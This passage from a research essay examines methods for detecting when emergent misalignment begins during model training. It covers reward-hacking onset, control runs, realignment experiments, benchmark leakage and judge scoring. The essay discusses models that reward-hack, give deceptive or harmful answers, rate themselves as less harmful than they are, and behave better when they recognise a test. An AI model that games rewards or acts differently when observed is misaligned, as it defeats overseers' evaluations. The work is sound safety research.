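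However, this adjustment can remove a real effect. If all five runs start hacking at step 100 and this makes them misaligned soon after, the step number predicts misalignment perfectly, and adding the hack rate cannot improve the prediction. The adjustment is more informative when runs start hacking at different times. Deng and colleagues found that the learning rate, the number of attempts and the curriculum can all change how hacking develops, even when training starts from the same model. Researchers could vary these settings deliberately, but they would need controls with the same settings, in case the settings affect misalignment other than through hacking.

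### Control runs, forecasts and fixed thresholds

Training could also cause misalignment without any hacking, and a no-hack control run tests for this. The possibility is a real concern because misalignment drifted slightly in the UK AI Security Institute's control run. If misalignment rises in the hackable environment but stays flat in the control, ordinary programming practice is unlikely to be the cause.

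Runs that happen not to learn the hack are a weaker control. In Jose and Stastny's environment, a model that never hacks earns almost no reward, so GRPO has almost nothing to reinforce, and the models in those runs probably changed very little. A good control has to let the model earn rewards without hacking, so that it trains about as much as the model that hacks.

Researchers can test whether a rule works beyond the data used to fit it by forecasting runs left out of the fit, but they have to leave out whole runs. If they leave out random checkpoints instead, they might forecast step 100 with a rule fitted to steps 90 and 110 of the same run, and the rule will look far better than it is. Nghiem and colleagues avoided this by testing their trait monitor on new datasets.

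Beigi and colleagues have a rule that others could test in this way. In their runs, sustained hacking began within about 20 steps of Φ reaching 0.55, within about 40 steps at 0.35, and after more than 60 steps at 0.15. Researchers could apply these numbers unchanged to new runs, then fit and test a similar rule for misaligned answers. Either rule would have to forecast better than the step number or the current hack rate, because both are easier to measure. If it did, researchers would be justified in using the signal for that training recipe, even without knowing why it worked.

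The evaluation also has to include runs in which nothing goes wrong. When a run never reaches the hacking threshold, Deng and colleagues set its onset to the last step. This keeps the run in the data but treats it much like a run that starts hacking at the end. A developer would also want to know how many harmless runs set off the alarm.

Fixing the thresholds before looking at the results prevents researchers from choosing the most impressive lead. With five plausible thresholds for each measure, there are 25 possible leads. For Φ, a new set of runs with the threshold fixed at 0.35 would be a stronger test than the original runs. Even thresholds fixed in advance can be unfair, as in the invented run with a lead of 40 steps and no delay. Researchers should therefore also state in advance how many answers they will test at each checkpoint, and report the lead for several pairs of thresholds.

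### Making misalignment fall again

If misalignment only rises during training, anything else that rises will seem to predict it. If researchers then make misalignment fall, a measure that merely reflects the amount of training will keep rising and no longer predict it.

Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, used this design to test whether models can report their own misalignment. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either wrong trivia answers or insecure code, then fine-tuned those models on correct answers or secure code. At each stage they measured how harmful the models' answers to 320 provocative prompts were, counting only the worst of ten answers to each prompt. They also asked the models to choose between good and bad actions in hypothetical situations, and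 to rate themselves.

The self-ratings combined four methods. In three, the model rated itself directly, for example by choosing between "harmless" and "harmful" or giving a number. In the fourth, the researchers assigned a language to each trait, and the model indicated its trait by answering an unrelated question in the matching language. The training data contained only trivia or code.

The original models scored close to zero on everything. After fine-tuning, the average scores for the three sizes, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

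| Training | Harmful answers | Harmful intentions | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| Wrong trivia, then correct trivia | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Insecure code, then secure code | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

All three measures rose and then fell, so the self-ratings reflected more than the amount of fine-tuning. Across the 15 versions of the models, self-ratings and harmful answers had a rank correlation of 0.79. Vaugrante and colleagues conclude that questioning a model can give useful information about its safety.

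Self-ratings can understate how harmful a model's answers are. On average, the realigned trivia models gave slightly more harmful answers than the insecure-code models (0.43 against 0.39), but rated themselves much less harmful (0.14 against 0.36). A self-rating threshold of 0.25 would have flagged the insecure-code models and missed the realigned ones. Most of the remaining harm came from the two smaller trivia models. Harmful answers from the full-sized model fell from 0.80 to 0.18, so the smaller two still averaged about 0.55, down from 0.67. Their self-ratings and stated intentions had recovered, but much of their harmful behaviour remained. In the smallest model trained on code, harmful answers rose slightly after realignment, from 0.21 to 0.23.

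The 15 versions also come from three original models, so they are not independent observations. Much of the correlation may reflect the large difference between the original models, which scored near zero on everything, and the misaligned ones. The researchers tested each model only at the end of a stage, so their results can't show which measure changes first. A self-rating is also unrelated to trivia or programming, so it isn't an in-domain signal. The equivalent test of an in-domain signal would measure the share of wrong trivia answers at each checkpoint, both as misalignment rises and as it falls.

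A common cause can also explain a correlation that persists when the trend reverses. If fine-tuning first strengthened and then weakened something like the misaligned persona OpenAI described, harmful answers and self-ratings would rise and fall together without the model examining its own behaviour. This may not matter to a developer who only wants a warning, but it would matter if later training taught the model to describe itself as harmless while the persona remained.

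In the closest existing experiment on reward hacking, Beigi and colleagues switched to the gold reward, and the hack rate fell but Φ did not. For a stronger test, researchers could switch each run at its own randomly chosen step, say between 120 and 240, leave some runs unswitched, and measure the signal and misaligned answers at every checkpoint. If misalignment began to fall soon after the switch in each run, a trend common to all runs could not explain it. Varying the switch times would also make the runs easier to tell apart, so the comparison Harris proposes could detect a connection with fewer runs.

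## Whether the test on unrelated tasks measures what it should

Better statistics cannot correct a test that measures the wrong thing. If a test overstates misalignment by the same amount at every checkpoint, a developer can still see when misalignment rises. An error that grows or shrinks during training is more serious, because it can create a false correlation between misbehaviour in training and misalignment on unrelated tasks, or hide a real one.

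Most studies of emergent misalignment use some version of Betley and colleagues' open-ended questions. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer usually counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold is meant to exclude nonsense.

### Trained behaviour that leaks into the test

One of the eight questions that researchers use most often is how to make money quickly. A model fine-tuned on risky financial advice is likely to answer with more of it, and the judge marks the answer as misaligned even though the model is only doing what it was trained to do. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from programming. Tests of dangerous content often ask for malware, which is close to the training task for a model trained on insecure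 code.

Leakage makes an in-domain signal look like a better predictor than it is. As the model learns to give bad financial advice, it gives more of it on both the training task and the test, so the two measures rise together even if nothing else about the model has changed. Leakage also makes misalignment on unrelated tasks seem to start earlier, which can hide a delay between it and misbehaviour on the training task.

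Researchers have used two methods to exclude overlap between the test and the training data. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) use a judge to decide whether each answer falls within the training domain, and only answers outside it can count as emergent misalignment. Domingues and colleagues remove overlapping items before testing. They sorted 3,202 items into 15 subject categories and, for each fine-tuned model, dropped the items that matched its training data.

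The remedies can give different results. In an invented example, a model trained on risky financial advice gives 100 answers, 20 of them to questions about money, and 12 of the 100 score below 30 for alignment:

| | Questions about money (20) | Other questions (80) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoherent | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Risky financial advice | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Bad in some other way | 1 | 4 | 5 |

Labelling the answers reduces the number of misaligned answers from 12 to 5, or 5%. Removing the questions about money leaves 80 answers, of which 6 are coherent and misaligned, or 7.5%. Two of those six are investment tips that the model gave when asked about something else, so removing questions doesn't exclude them. If an earlier checkpoint gave six pieces of risky financial advice and no other bad answers, its score would be 6% without a correction, already above an onset threshold of 5%, but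 zero with labelled answers.

Labelling can understate misalignment at late checkpoints. If the model starts to answer nearly every question with an investment tip, its score falls because the tips replace answers that might have revealed something worse. Removing items avoids this and gives every checkpoint of a run the same test, but it discards a lot of data, and models trained on different material end up taking different tests. Domingues and colleagues found that only 16 of 400 items on sycophancy, and 1 of 400 on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, could be used across their training datasets.

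Their results also suggest that leakage affects the standard questions. Averaged over eight models, the misalignment rate on the eight questions was 18% after training on wrong financial advice, 17% after training on sycophantic answers and 8% after training on invented facts. On the benchmark with matching items removed, however, the sycophantic answers and the invented facts each had more than twice the effect of the financial advice. The question about money could account for part of this discrepancy, but Domingues and colleagues do not test that explanation.

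Orgad and colleagues needed the distinction for their experiment. They identified a small number of weights that supported bad advice in a model already trained to give it, then set those weights to zero before fine-tuning. The altered models learned to give bad advice as well as unaltered ones did, but became less misaligned outside the training domain. Counting all bad answers together would have understated this difference.

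Both remedies define the domain by subject, which may be too narrow. Askin and colleagues found that misalignment spreads more easily to a new subject than to a new kind of task, and many of the standard questions invite advice. One of Orgad and colleagues' models, trained on risky financial advice, told a bored user to try street racing. This counts as emergent misalignment because it has nothing to do with finance, but it is still risky advice, like the training data.

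### Bad answers without bad intent

Training on harmless data can also produce answers that are scored as misaligned. One group fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on ordinary datasets that included fiction, customer service and database queries. The usual scoring method indicated emergent misalignment, but when the researchers read the answers, they found that many were not examples of it. The model trained on fiction wrote pages of rambling satire in reply to someone who wanted to scuba dive. Models trained to produce structured output answered personal questions with database queries, which the judge marked as misaligned. The customer-service model told a user it was safe to put a metal rod into one hole of an electrical outlet, probably because it lacked the knowledge to answer correctly.

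The researchers then described the training data to the judge and told it to ignore trained behaviour and incidental habits of style. The measured rates of misalignment fell, leaving only traces on certain types of question after training on finance and fiction. This correction may go too far, since a judge given an innocent explanation may apply it too readily. The advice about the outlet could kill someone whatever the reason for it, but it is poor evidence that the model has become malicious.

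These errors probably become more common as training continues, because the model picks up more of the style of its training data and may lose other skills. Later checkpoints would then look more misaligned, and false positives would rise as training loss fell.

A closely matched control removes much of this bias. For 12 of their 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues trained a second model on good answers to the same prompts. They measure the effect of training as

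shift = (rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

so 0 means no change and 1 means that every scored answer shows the bad behaviour. The average shift was 0.23 for the bad datasets and −0.02 for the controls. The exception was insecure code, whose control used secure code written for mostly different prompts. One model, Ministral-3-14B, had a shift of 0.275 after training on the secure code. For that model, some of the apparent effect of insecure code may come from training on code of any kind.

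The size of the result also depends on the baseline. Training on bad data increased deception by 0.43 relative to the original models and by 0.54 relative to models trained on good data, because the good data made models less deceptive. A developer needs to use the same baseline at every checkpoint.

A loss of coherence can also distort the scores. In Qwen3-8B, the share of coherent answers fell by an average of 26.5 percentage points after fine-tuning. The test discards incoherent answers, so a late checkpoint's score rests on fewer answers than an early one's, and possibly on easier questions. Domingues and colleagues repeated their analysis using only items they could score both before and after training, and the ranking of the shifts did not change. Lost knowledge doesn't explain much of the shifts either. For the four behaviours where a wrong answer could simply be a mistake, the correlation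 between the shift and the change in general ability was never stronger than −0.27. However, Ministral-3-14B had the largest shift and also lost the most ability, nearly 7 percentage points.

### Eight questions or forty-eight

Betley and colleagues chose the eight well-known questions after seeing the results, because the answers were interesting. They had also fixed a set of 48 questions in advance. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, the insecure-code model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on the eight questions and about 6% of the time on the 48. With an onset threshold of 10%, it would count as misaligned on the eight questions but not on the 48.

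Questions chosen for their striking answers can show that an effect exists, and may show it earlier, but they give a poor estimate of how common misalignment is. They can also make its onset look sudden or general when it isn't. If one of eight questions goes from 0% to 80% bad answers, the average rises by 10 percentage points, even though the answers to the other seven don't change. With 48 questions, the average would rise by less than 2 points.

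Asking the same questions more often doesn't solve this. *An Emergent Mirage* collected 50 answers to each of the eight questions at each checkpoint it tested. Those 400 answers measure precisely how the model responds to eight prompts, but they contain much less information about its general behaviour than answers to 400 different prompts would.

Even a large set of questions can miss some kinds of bad behaviour if the questions are all similar. Domingues and colleagues compared the standard questions with their own benchmark, which measures eight types of bad behaviour separately. The rate on the eight questions left 40.5% of the variation in those behaviours unexplained. Using all 56 questions reduced this only to 35.8%.

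When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o, the result also depended on which test they used. Misalignment rose by 23.1 percentage points on a test of deception, 19.5 on TruthfulQA and 13.4 on their own sentence completions. If the same threshold marked the start of misalignment on all three, it would probably seem to start first on the deception test.

The cut-offs for alignment and coherence seem to matter less, at least for ranking models. Domingues and colleagues tried 15 combinations, and the order of their eight models hardly changed. But a developer looking for when misalignment begins needs the size of the score as well as the order. Earlier work they cite found that a different judge or cut-off could substantially change the measured rate of misalignment for identical answers, so changing the judge partway through a run could be mistaken for a change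 in the model.

### The length of prompts and answers

The length of the test prompts can also affect the score. Researchers disagree about whether mixing harmless examples into the training data prevents emergent misalignment. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* attributes much of this disagreement to the evaluation, based on experiments with Qwen models of 7 and 32 billion parameters. The standard questions are short, and longer prompts considerably changed the measured misalignment in both models.

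One possible reason is that a prompt's length affects how closely it resembles the training data, which matters for models that show misalignment only when given cues from training. A developer who used short questions in one run and long scenarios in the next could mistake the effect of the new format for a change in the model. Using the same prompts throughout would avoid that, but the developer might still reach the wrong conclusion if the model's misalignment developed mainly on prompts of another length.

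In *An Emergent Mirage*, the length of the training answers misled the researchers. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The model became misaligned in the first phase and recovered after only about 40 safe examples in the second. It stayed aligned in the third phase, so the safe advice seemed to have protected it from the risky advice.

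The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, a model that had recovered could become misaligned again, so the immunity had come from how they had built the dataset. The effect on the fast recovery is less clear. According to the abstract, it largely disappeared, but the results section still describes fast realignment after the lengths were matched. Either way, an experiment that switches from bad data to good data to test whether a signal falls with misalignment should use datasets that are similar in form.

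The same study looked for internal changes that might mark the onset of misalignment. The researchers trained a small set of added weights, v, and measured whether its path changed direction at each step t:

turn(t) = cos( v(t − 5) − v(t), v(t + 5) − v(t) )

The value is −1 if the weights are moving in a straight line and +1 if they reverse. Earlier work found a sharp turn near the onset of misalignment. Here there was a sharp turn around step 200 of the first phase, but it did not match the rise in misaligned answers. In later phases the value had many peaks and troughs, whether the model was getting better or worse. The size of the training updates did not reliably mark the onset of misalignment either.

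This is weaker evidence against internal signals than it appears. The researchers tested behaviour at only every 25th checkpoint, used the eight standard questions, and did not exclude financial advice from the misaligned answers. Such a coarse test could miss a real match between a turn in the weights and the start of broader misalignment. The experiment also used only one model, and Nghiem and colleagues had more success with a different internal measure, the movement of activations along several traits.

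### What an average hides

A single misalignment score can stay flat while one kind of behaviour gets worse. Domingues and colleagues built a benchmark that covers abusive content, hostility to humans, dangerous content, help with weapons of mass destruction, deception, discrimination, invented facts and sycophancy. Each category has about 400 items and its own scoring instructions. They applied the benchmark to eight open models, each fine-tuned separately on each of 13 datasets.

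After training on insecure code, the models' average rate of misaligned answers to the eight standard questions was 0.00, but discrimination had shifted by 0.18. After training on wrong mathematics, the rate was again 0.00, but deception had shifted by 0.31. A developer who relied only on the standard questions would have concluded that neither dataset did any harm.

The standard score gives a fair idea of how much a model has changed, but a poor idea of the ways in which it has changed. Across the 104 fine-tuned models, the rate on the eight questions had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the average shift. The eight behaviours also tend to rise together, and one common component accounts for 77.5% of the variation once differences between datasets are removed.

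Among the fine-tuned models, 1,317 pairs had identical rates on the eight questions. In 68% of these pairs, at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20. Many of the pairs probably had a rate of zero, since exact ties are otherwise unlikely. If so, the problem is most serious at low rates, where an early checkpoint would normally be. At high rates, the models behaved more alike.

Deception was the behaviour that the standard score tracked worst, and it is also among the hardest to measure. The benchmark's two judges agreed with a human annotator on deception at only 0.44 and 0.36, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Each comparison used about 22 answers, so the margins of error are wide. The models were deceptive in 40 to 70% of scored answers before any fine-tuning, which makes the shifts look large. Gemma-4-31B had an average deception shift of 0.425, but its rate of deceptive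 answers rose by only 12 percentage points.

When a change begins in one behaviour, averaging across all eight tends to make it show up at a later checkpoint. If deception rises by 0.3 and the other seven behaviours stay the same, the average rises by less than 0.04. An average can also make misalignment look more widespread than it is, as in the UK AI Security Institute's experiment, where one scenario produced most of the score. Tracking each behaviour separately avoids both problems but gives eight chances of a false alarm at every checkpoint, so a developer would need stricter thresholds or a second test to confirm that a behaviour had crossed its threshold.

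Domingues and colleagues tested only the original and final models, with one run for each combination of model and dataset, so they cannot say which behaviour changes first. If deception regularly rose before hostility to humans, for example, it could serve as a warning. Finding out would require running the benchmark throughout training.

### Models that notice the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better. If it recognises tests more often as training continues, measured misalignment can fall even though the model is no safer. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that a model's awareness of being evaluated rose during a training run. OpenAI's metagaming study found a similar rise in o3.

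A simple calculation shows how this could affect a comparison of checkpoints. Suppose that a model never misbehaves when it notices a test. Then

measured rate = (1 − share of tests noticed) · rate when the test goes unnoticed

If the model notices 5% of tests at an early checkpoint, behaves well in those, and misbehaves in 10% of the others, the measured rate of misbehaviour is 9.5%. If it later notices 25% and misbehaves in 12.5% of the others, the measured rate is 9.4%. It now misbehaves a quarter more often outside tests, but the measured rate has fallen slightly.

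If a model behaved well whenever it noticed that it was in a misalignment test, hacking would look like a worse predictor of misalignment than it is. Late in training, the hack rate could keep rising while measured misalignment did not, and the developer might conclude that hacking had stopped spreading to other tasks. The tests could also overstate misalignment, since a model that takes a scenario for fiction might misbehave more readily than it would in real work.

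The eight standard questions are especially easy for a model to recognise because they have appeared in many papers since 2025. Domingues and colleagues cannot rule out that their models saw some of the benchmark's items during original training. Their two newest models shifted least, which would fit that explanation. For one of these models, Qwen3.8-27B, Domingues and colleagues suggest another reason, that the fine-tuning method left much of the network untouched. Familiarity from original training affects comparisons between models more than comparisons between checkpoints, because every checkpoint of a run starts with the same knowledge.

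A developer can count at each checkpoint how often the model's written reasoning mentions being tested. If the misalignment score falls as this count rises, that would be a reason to distrust the lower scores. A flat count would be less informative, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.
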